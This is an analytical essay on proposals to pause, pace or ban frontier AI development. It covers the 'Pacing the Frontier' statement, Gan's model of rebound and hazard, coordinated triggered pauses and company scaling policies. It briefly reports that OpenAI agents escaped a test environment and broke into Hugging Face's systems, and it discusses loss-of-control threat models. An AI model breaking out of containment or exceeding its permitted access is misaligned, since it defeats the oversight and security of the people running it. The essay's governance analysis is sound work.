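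For campaigners, a ban on superintelligence has clear advantages over a compute cap, because people can have an opinion on it without understanding FLOP, better algorithms do not make it outdated, and it leaves existing products alone. The ban is harder for inspectors to apply, because they cannot test a model for superintelligence before it is trained. A government would therefore have to turn the ban into rules about things it can observe, such as compute, chips or research on automating AI development. Depending on those rules, the result could be a compute cap or something close to a full pause.

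A ban on superintelligence does not fit any of the four options until someone writes the rules. Like a pause, it limits capability, but the limit is above today's frontier, so developers could keep scaling until they came near it. People who think superintelligence is decades away could support the ban without wanting any change this year, but those who expect automated research to produce it soon would have to stop that research almost immediately to comply.

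Supporters of a halt sometimes argue that it also appeals to people who don't fear losing control of AI, because it would reduce mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states. That is plausible for a halt to all frontier development. A ban only on superintelligence would do less about jobs or misuse, since AI systems can displace workers and help criminals long before they exceed humans at everything.

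By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence outright. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup of AI news, said it no longer seemed so crazy to think such a bill might pass. This is one commentator's impression, and members of Congress can introduce a bill without wider support.

### A request for tools

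The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, from late July 2026, came from people inside the AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. About a week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

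*Pacing the Frontier* asks only for tools, so it restricts nothing. Its signatories do not specify who would use the tools, when or how hard. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article about it, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, carries a headline about an "AI slowdown plan" but makes clear that the employees were not asking any company to slow down at the time.

Early signatures came mostly from three companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July, when the statement appeared:

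| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable record of staff. Even on a generous reading, more than nine in ten employees had not signed, though the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic had. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, but OpenAI said the need to pace development would come "at some point in the future". thezvi noticed hardly any signatories from Elon Musk's AI company.

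The signatories' comments leave unclear what "pace" would restrict. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote of pacing "the riskiest capabilities", while Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wrote of pacing progress towards automated AI research. These could be different policies, because a government could restrict work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and leave automated research alone, or do the reverse.

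The signatories disagree just as much about how far to go. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as @viemccoy signed but opposes a stop, and promised to fight a pause that lasts forever. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. The Decoder reports that he signed because he thinks a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

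They also disagree on who should act. Ilya Sutskever believes restraint works only if it is international. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. The labs could hardly do this without facing the antitrust problem, which Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentions, in comments collected by thezvi, as one of the obstacles to any slowdown.

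Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". He is probably right about most of them at present, but Carroll's comment shows that this isn't true of everyone, and it is little guide to what they would want after another incident. All these people could sign the statement because it postpones the questions on which they disagree.

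### Objections to the word "pace"

Soares saw that postponement as the problem. In a clause-by-clause commentary that thezvi reprints, he called the statement progress but thought it softened the danger, and he described "pace" as a weasel word. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research accelerates out of control. He also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks" because a politician can read it as referring to models that break out of test environments, while a signatory may mean the replacement of humanity. He objected that nobody would open a safety notice about a bridge by mentioning how much it could improve people's commute.

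thezvi agrees that Soares's sentence is better and still defends the wording. In his view "stop" would have cost the statement many signatures, and the ambiguity was deliberate. He values "pace" precisely because it differs from earlier terms such as pause and shutdown, and because employees can support preparation without agreeing that the time to act has come. Both of them have a point, because they judge the text by different purposes. As a way of showing that many insiders are worried, it gains from a word that nearly everyone can accept. As an instruction to a government it is weak, since officials could satisfy it with a research programme that never restrains anyone.

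Tim Fist, one of the researchers who had called pacing a vague term, said the statement does not specify a form of intervention or offer evidence that would convince lawmakers. He would start by building up the government's ability to monitor AI development and by enforcing export controls on chips. A reader of thezvi's post doubted that the statement could work at all. The reader argued that open letters from employees succeed when they put pressure on their own management, but this one was aimed at a government that does not want to give international bodies control over a key military technology.

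In September the companies' chief executives began using the word too. Amodei published an essay under nearly the same title, and AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, also agreed. In The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei attributes the industry's change of mind to changes in the technology. He says the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act coherently as agents or to carry out significant cyberattacks.

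In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to want someone else to set and check the limit, though it does not make its proposal wrong.

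Campaign groups objected to leaving decisions about AI development to companies before the companies adopted the word "pacing". The Future of Life Institute's letter said such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and the first sentence of PauseAI's proposal includes the phrase "democratic control". Da Rui and Fournes argue that some company leaders stay in the race only because they believe it is inevitable, and that a treaty would offer them a way out. They describe others as reckless and unwilling to stop by choice, so a treaty has to bind them. In either case, voluntary pacing by companies is at most a first step. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported on 14 September that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

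The main campaign texts answer the five questions as follows. "Open" means the text leaves the answer to later negotiation or to the reader.

| Text | What does it restrict, and is it a level or a rate? | Whom does it bind, and how? | When does it start and end? | Closest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4; a level | All AI labs, by promise; otherwise governments, by moratorium | At once; at least six months | Coordinated scaling pause |
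| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs and chip clusters; a falling level | All countries, including non-signatories, by agreement and force | At once; indefinite | Internationally enforced compute cap, close to a full pause |
| Treaty letter, 2023 | Compute per model; a falling level | States, by treaty with a compliance commission | Open | Internationally enforced compute cap |
| PauseAI, February 2025 | Training of general AI above set size, compute or test score; a level | Single countries at once, then all by treaty | At once; ends for each model when its safety can be guaranteed | Compute cap with a capability test |
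| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence; a level above today's frontier | Open | Open; ends with scientific consensus and public support | None until it has rules |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; later the pace of automated AI development | Nobody yet; the request goes to the US government | Open | Preparation for a slowdown or a pause |

### What the polls can show

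Campaigners use polls to argue that the public already supports them. In both versions of its proposal, PauseAI puts American support for a pause at 64 to 69 per cent. The text does not give the question, sample or date next to the figures, so readers cannot tell what respondents supported. They may have had in mind six months or several decades, a promise by companies or a treaty. PauseAI kept the same figures when it changed its demand from pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4 to pausing the most powerful general systems, so respondents cannot have been choosing between the two wordings.

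PauseAI's *Theory of Change* stretches the evidence further by claiming public support for the movement's proposed global halt on the grounds that by far most people already want AI to be slowed down. But people who want slower progress do not necessarily want a halt. Most people who want a halt would presumably prefer a slowdown to nothing, so a question about slowing should attract at least as much support as a question about halting. A large majority for slowing is therefore weak evidence of how many people support a halt.

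An anecdote from the forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article shows how easily people move between the options. A reader sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One concluded that it made sense to slow development drastically until safety measures were in place, and another that it made sense to introduce safeguards. Yudkowsky had asked for neither. Four friends are too few to generalize from, but a pollster who recorded both answers as agreement with the article would have been wrong about which policies the friends supported.

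The polls are also in some tension with the movement's own picture of the public. Da Rui and Fournes describe most people as oblivious to catastrophic risk from AI, and the public as only just starting to notice the problem. If that is right, many of the people who told pollsters they supported a pause had probably not thought about it before. Such opinions can be sincere, but they tend to depend on how the question describes the danger and the drawbacks of a pause. Da Rui and Fournes also have a political reason not to rely on them. They argue that politicians react to voters who write to them and remember the issue at the next election, and that widespread private concern puts almost no pressure on anyone until somebody organises it. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's conference in Brussels that she agreed with its position but needed more public support.

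None of these figures shows whether support differs between a pause, a slowdown and a ban on superintelligence. It may well differ, because a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something nobody has yet, whereas a pause may delay next year's products and medical research. The word "ban" may also put off people who would accept "not until it is safe". To measure any difference, a pollster would have to ask comparable groups questions that differ only in the restriction. One group could read about a six-month stop to training larger models, another about a limit that halves the speed of progress, and a third about a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Each question would also have to mention who enforces the rule and what happens if other countries do not join, because the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* already disagree on those points.

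## Specifying a full pause

Writing a full pause into law requires more detail than campaigning for one or polling people about it. A full pause stops all work that raises frontier capability, and developers raise capability in several ways that do not look like training. The drafter has to specify whether each of the developers' activities is stopped or allowed.

### What to stop and what to allow

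Pre-training is the easiest item to specify because it uses the most chips at one time. A drafter may overlook training runs already under way on the starting date. If a company is allowed to finish such a run, it will have a stronger model during the pause. The text should say whether the company must stop the run, and whether it may keep the partly trained model and resume training later.

A pause proposal needs to specify how it treats reinforcement learning and other post-training. If it bans only pre-training, a developer can still make an existing base model more capable by training it for months on programming or mathematics problems. But developers also use post-training to repair models, for instance to stop one from helping with cyberattacks, and a ban without exceptions would prevent these repairs. An exception for repairs needs a test, such as requiring that the repaired model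 score no higher than before on a fixed set of capability evaluations.

If algorithm research continues, today's best model stays the same, but the next one becomes better and cheaper to train. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, two years of research would make methods nine times as efficient. Drafters can stop experiments that need many chips, but stopping people from thinking or running small tests is much harder. Some proposals, including MIRI's, try to do so by restricting the research itself.

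Generating data for later training looks like ordinary use of a finished model. A developer can have a model write millions of solutions to programming problems, check them automatically and store the correct ones. The model does not change during the pause, but by the time the pause ends the developer has already prepared much of its next training run.

People who expect recursive self-improvement worry most about companies using models internally for AI research. If the pause doesn't cover this, a company can set thousands of copies of its best model to propose methods, write code and reanalyse old experiments. If it has a large archive of past results, it could learn a good deal without training anything.

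Buying chips does not raise capability by itself, so a pause on "work that raises capability" may not cover it. If purchases continue, developers restart with far more compute than they had when they stopped. If purchases end, chip makers lose their orders and companies cannot expand the services they are still allowed to sell. A drafter could allow purchases up to a set total, or only to replace existing chips.

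Most proposals let companies keep serving existing models, since people and businesses depend on them. Without further limits, companies can turn customers' conversations into training data. They can also improve the software around a model, giving it better tools or more time to reason, which makes it more capable without changing its parameters. A strict pause would freeze that software too, except for security fixes.

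### Requiring all compute to serve customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a single rule that would replace much of this list. Frontier companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, and leave idle whatever they could not sell. That would leave no compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning, large experiments or AI systems that do research. The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause with essentially no preparation. It regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

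The rule would greatly change companies' businesses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73 per cent of one frontier lab's compute spending, according to its accounts, went to uses other than serving paying customers. If compute is divided like spending, that lab would have to give its customers at least 3.7 times as much compute as before. It is uncertain whether they would buy it. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic writes that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but also that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

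The AI Futures Project acknowledges two main loopholes. Companies might generate data early and store it for later training. An outside firm could also buy inference from a company, use it to generate and grade training examples, and send them back. For its allocation rules in general, the group suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or other records of external use. In a pause, that agreement has to continue after the pause ends, because stored data only becomes useful when training restarts.

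The other leak is that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. If engineers halve the computation needed per answer, the same chips can serve twice as many customers or let a model reason twice as long. Later training also becomes more efficient, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce a very large number of attempts. A government could forbid companies from deploying such improvements, but engineers would still know how to make them.

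The rule also doesn't limit chip purchases, and it takes compute away from safety research. The AI Futures Project wants to reserve some compute for safety during a pause, but warns that auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and that even genuine safety research can advance capabilities. It also doubts that anyone could quickly set up a robust version of the rule for a pause between countries. Each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time unless it had prepared, in which case it could refit data centres so that the chips can run models but not train them.

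### The five-year pause in Plan A

A month earlier, the same group, the AI Futures Project, had described a much longer pause in *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

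*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the plan's main dates. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, let AI development continue under joint rules, pause it in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open. Training may take place only in audited clusters, so the pause stops the frontier from advancing without ending every training run. The pause may continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, according to a summary of Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

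Plan A also includes an earlier, blunter pause. According to a blogger's *Executive summary*, the whole world first stops all new training runs, probably by restricting data centres to inference, while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under a regime in which frontier companies publish their algorithms. The later pause instead allows time for safety research at a chosen level of capability, so saying that somebody "supports Plan A's pause" is ambiguous.

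The plan caps the growth of compute, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes joint control over new chips and a record of where existing ones are. The AI Futures Project also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed.

### Gan's model of progress and danger

Gan's economic model makes it possible to work out what a pause would do under stated assumptions. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering, and at 1 it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The rate at which capability rises is

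speed = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where K is the developer's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is research productivity, which grows with F because stronger models are better at AI research. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. A pause sets x to zero, so capability stops rising, but K can keep growing.

The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan describes it by a hazard, roughly the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened before:

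hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, where k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both terms by the same proportion, and every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. During a pause F stays fixed, so the second term is zero and the first shrinks as researchers learn more about safety.

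All the values Gan puts into these equations are assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time from F = 0 to F = 1 without restraint | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe in that time | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's choice |
| Research productivity at F = 1 | 10 times that at F = 0 | Gan's choice |
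| Normal division of compute | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Gan's choice |
| Sources of danger without restraint | Half from having models, half from training stronger ones | Gan's choice |
| Growth of S with 5% of compute | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the 75% to about 40% |

The last value matters most for judging a pause, and it has the weakest basis. Gan obtains it by treating the AI Futures Project's regulation as if it were a 12-month pause, which adds an assumption to a guess. Many people also consider 75 per cent far too high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent.

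### The rebound when a pause ends

The best-known objection to a pause is the overhang mentioned earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate, a pause slows algorithmic progress a little and hardware progress not at all, so AI advances in one large jump when the pause ends instead of in many small steps. Small steps are safer because developers can find and correct faults in relatively simple systems first. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder".

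With Gan's values, compute doubles four times during a two-year pause, so developers restart with 2^4 = 16 times as much. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so theirs is 4 times what it was. If the pause began at F = 0 and a developer immediately returns to spending half its compute on capability research, it initially advances four times as fast as it would have without the pause.

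The whole climb to F = 1 also becomes shorter. Progress in the model depends on accumulated research effort, which without a pause grows in proportion to 2^(t/12) − 1 after t months. The climb then takes 18 months, so it needs 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of effort. After the pause the developer accumulates effort four times as fast and reaches 1.83 units in about six and a half months. A 24-month pause therefore delays F = 1 by only about twelve and a half months.

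Safety knowledge, by contrast, lowers hazard. At the normal 5 per cent of compute, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S and multiplies hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. The effect depends heavily on how the developer uses its compute during the pause. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers learn from models already in use, so some learning continues even if all compute goes to serving customers.

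| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Hazard multiplier after one year | Hazard multiplier after two years | Hazard just after a two-year pause, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | 0.5 times normal | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Safety research keeps its 5% | Normal | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Safety research also gets the 50% freed from capability research | 2.16 times normal | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

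The last column includes the rebound. Quadrupling the speed quadruples the danger from training stronger models but doesn't change the danger from having them. These two dangers are equal without a pause, so the total rises by a factor of 2.5 before safety knowledge reduces it. On these assumptions, two years of safety research more than offset the rebound, but a pause in which all compute serves customers barely offsets it.

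The comparison favors pausing more than many critics would accept, because in Gan's model the danger of training a stronger AI system does not depend on speed, and faster progress shortens the time spent with each dangerous system. Oddly, a 12-month pause at F = 0 therefore lowers the modeled probability of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing.

People who fear a rebound think fast gains are more dangerous than slow ones, and Gan acknowledges that his result would change if they are right. If the danger of each gain rose in proportion to speed, the first gains after a two-year pause would be four times as dangerous before counting safety knowledge. With normal safety research, they would still be only about half as dangerous as without a pause (4 × 0.13). If all compute had gone to serving customers instead, they would be about 1.4 times as dangerous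 (4 × 0.36). Nobody knows how danger depends on speed, so a drafter has good reason not to rely on safety research alone to offset the rebound.

One direct remedy is for governments to stop compute from accumulating, as Plan A would. Without such a limit, Gan's doubling rate would leave about a thousand times as much compute after five years, and 32 times the research capacity. A large stockpile also makes a secret restart faster, which is the central problem in Gan's model of an agreement between two countries. The other remedy is to limit what developers may do with the stockpile when the pause ends. After a two-year pause, a developer that spent 3 per cent of its compute on capability research instead of 50 would advance at the original speed. This limit would have to stay in force after the pause, when companies will be most impatient.

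### Whether a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a broader case against pausing in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. She predicted, among other things, that if some countries did not join, secret labs inside the pausing countries would rent computers abroad, the researchers who care least about safety would work remotely for foreign companies, and foreign governments would invest heavily to get ahead. As the other countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause quickly, which would make a gradual restart less likely.

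David Manheim answered that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, citing limits on nuclear arms and the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, observed that many countries had built nuclear weapons anyway, and Manheim conceded that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued. The precedents suggest that rivals can restrain themselves, but industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and a country that gives up frontier AI has no comparable substitute.

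Gan's simulations give some support to both sides. If two countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, it falls to 29 per cent, but the leader cannot pause for longer without being overtaken. If both pause for 24 months, it falls to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to reach F = 1 also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until that country reaches F = 1 itself, the probability is 99 per cent with a race, 94 per cent with the leader's pause and 79 per cent with the joint pause. In that case Belrose is largely right about unilateral pauses, though pausing is still no worse than racing.

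Belrose also expected companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building systems that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them better. A pause that lists forbidden activities is less vulnerable to this than one that bans models above a certain size. But it forbids more research, so more work would need review. This makes it more vulnerable to her objection that safety researchers would need government approval in case their work advanced capabilities.

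A pause might also never end. Matthew Barnett noted in the same debate that some supposedly temporary moratoriums, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, became permanent. He expected an indefinite pause either to collapse in a sudden rebound or to require increasingly harsh international pressure. Manheim doubted that governments would keep a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate, thinks a long pause is itself dangerous. He guesses that AI has about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world, but that without AI, the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century is above 50 per cent. He still favours short, carefully designed pauses. Barnett's concern is a reason to write the conditions for restarting into the original text.

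### What to do with the time

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023 because he questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment with models as weak as those of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Belrose made a related argument in 2023, that alignment research done before capable models existed had led the field into dead ends.

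Amodei's answer supports using extra time for safety research, though he wants to gain that time by pacing and rejects a halt to training. His answer also depends on how much protection the research produces, which Gan notes nobody has measured. A pause that sends all compute to customers is hard to defend on Amodei's grounds, because it gives researchers time but takes away the compute they need to study the models.

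His reasoning also raises the question of when to pause, since a later pause gives researchers better models to study. Gan tests this for a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the freed compute, followed by a restart at the original speed. On his standard assumptions, pausing at once (F = 0) is best and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive by F = 1 and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later models. It is then best to start the pause after about nine months, but the resulting 27 per cent probability of catastrophe is only slightly lower than the 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

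A drafter who accepts Amodei's reasons for wanting more time has to make room for safety research in the list of activities. Some of this research, such as examining the inside of a trained model, needs no further training. But researchers who want to know whether a different way of training produces a more honest model have to train one. They can't do that if the text bans all training. If it allows training for safety research, somebody has to set a limit on size or capability and decide which experiments qualify.

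## Specifying a coordinated scaling pause

In a coordinated scaling pause, developers try to escape a prisoner's dilemma. All might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each would lose too much by slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described in July 2026.

Developers can coordinate a scaling pause in two ways. In a dated pause, none of them trains a model above a stated size from an agreed date. In a triggered pause, they all keep training until a model fails an agreed test.

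A dated pause still lets developers serve customers, improve existing models through post-training, run small experiments, generate data and buy chips. Someone drafting a full pause has to rule out these activities one by one, whereas a dated pause allows them by design. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause of this kind, starting immediately.

A triggered pause lets all development continue, including the largest training runs, until somebody finds evidence of danger. It puts little burden on developers before then, and researchers can afterwards study a model that has the dangerous ability. A dated pause imposes the same burden whether or not the models are dangerous, but it can start without anyone measuring danger, and developers can plan for it.

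The main weakness of a trigger is that the dangerous model already exists when the pause begins. Somebody could steal it, or it could do harm during testing. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 during a test of how well they could exploit software vulnerabilities.

### The five steps of a triggered pause

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the triggered design in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe five steps:

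1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models.
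4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and makes it safer. It also prepares controls on how people may use the model.
5. The developers resume work once the model meets a safety threshold.

This scheme goes further than the definition of a coordinated scaling pause because it also restricts deployment, but it is narrower because a developer may keep scaling any model that is not similar to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett also think developers should arguably stop related research, rather than just stop publishing it, but they are less sure about this.

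As in a full pause, the text needs an exception for repairs, because the second step stops the fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) that the fourth step may require. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and compute for safety work and capping any resulting gain in capability.

They leave the danger threshold open. It should be high, because a pause is very disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models fall below it. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The respondents may have had different thresholds in mind, so their agreement is less useful than it looks.

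Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for resuming training than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could make a small change that brings the model just below the danger threshold, resume training and fail again a few weeks later.

### From voluntary pausing to a legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. They follow largely the same steps but differ in what binds the developers and who makes the decisions.

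| Version | What binds the developers | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody officially; whistleblowers may come forward | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
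| Required pausing | A law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest of the four to introduce, but Alaga and Schuett consider it the worst. Developers would publish their test results so that outsiders could comment and press them to stop. But a developer that tests its own models can choose tests the models will pass, and public attention may fade between incidents.

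A contract is more binding, but courts often order a company that breaks one to pay damages rather than do what it promised. A developer could therefore decide that continuing to train was worth paying the damages. Alaga and Schuett suggest linking the penalty to revenue. They also propose a variant in which pausing is a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

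They find the mutual auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would be effective and what developers might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer. However, developers may not want to give a single organisation that much power. If they can choose among several auditors, each developer has a reason to look for a lenient one.

In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a legal duty. Only this version gives a democratically accountable body a part in the decision, but passing a law takes time, and regulators may be reluctant to use their powers.

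### A case with three developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agreed to pause if any model breaks into a simulated company network in more than 10 of 50 attempts. All three are training new models when the auditor tests them:

| Developer | Training compute so far | Successful break-ins out of 50 | Position in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 12 | Leader |
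| Birch | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 | Two months behind |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | Three months behind |

Alder's model fails, so Alder stops training it. Whether Birch and Cedar also have to stop depends on what "similar" means, which Alaga and Schuett leave to further research. They mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria. If "similar" means within a factor of two in compute, Birch has to stop. Cedar may continue, although its model is nearly as good at breaking into networks as Alder's. The result is reversed if "similar" means within five successful break-ins of the failed model. A rule that stops developers who meet either criterion would stop both Birch and Cedar, but it would also stop more work that is harmless.

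Alder might also dispute the result. A model that succeeds in 15 per cent of attempts on average, below the 20 per cent threshold, would still exceed the threshold in about one in eight 50-attempt tests. If the auditor tested ten such models, the chance of at least one triggering a pause would be roughly 70 per cent. With 500 attempts per test, such a model would exceed the threshold in only about one test in a thousand. The agreement should therefore specify the number of attempts and whether a developer can demand a second test.

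After six weeks of repairs, Alder's model succeeds in 4 of 50 attempts on the original tasks but in 9 of 50 on new ones. Suppose the safety threshold is 5 of 50, and the agreement does not say whether the new tasks count. If Alder decides whether to resume, it probably will. If all three vote, their commercial interests may determine the result. Cedar has kept training under the compute rule and gains from every week of delay, while Birch has stopped because of somebody else's model and wants the pause to end. An auditor would have less reason to favour one side, but would still have to judge whether the repair works or Alder has merely trained the model to pass a familiar test.

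If Cedar keeps training for two months while Alder stands still, Alder's lead shrinks from three months to one. A pause can also help the leader. Suppose Cedar is about to overtake Alder, and Alder has an old model it no longer needs. Alder could make that model fail its tests, which would stop Cedar's training under the rule based on test results.

Alaga and Schuett recognise that leading developers might trigger false pauses to delay competitors, and that developers who have fallen behind might do so to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, but also suggest keeping some of the tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. Transparency and secrecy are hard to combine if developers run the tests themselves, but an auditor could keep the tasks secret and still check that nobody had manipulated the result.

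### If-then policies as triggers for one company

Several AI companies have adopted if-then policies with a similar trigger. If a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. Anthropic's version is called a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called a Preparedness Framework. These policies contain most of Alaga and Schuett's scheme but not its third step, in which other developers also pause. The company also usually sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it and can change the policy.

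In October 2023, AI safety researchers disputed whether responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were pauses. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone who wants a pause presumably has in mind a condition for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. Simeon Campos replied in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the policies left the acceptable level of risk vague and that their name made continued scaling sound like the responsible default.

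Part of the disagreement is about what developers should do by default. An if-then policy lets them continue until a test shows that they should stop, but people who think today's models are already too dangerous want them to stop until they can show that it is safe to continue. Hubinger is right that a strict policy can produce a real pause at one company, but such a policy is not a coordinated scaling pause, and it restrains the company only while the company keeps it.

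Anthropic's policy later showed how much that last condition matters. Semafor's February 2026 article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes commercial sense for a company that expects a rival to take its place, but it removes the pledge when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

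In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its conditions included participation by several well-resourced developers in several countries, and it said a credible pause had to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic had thus moved from a promise about its own conduct to an offer that takes effect only if others accept it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November essay by the company's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. It adds that Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is still an if-then commitment, but it has no test, and only Anthropic can decide whether the condition has been met.

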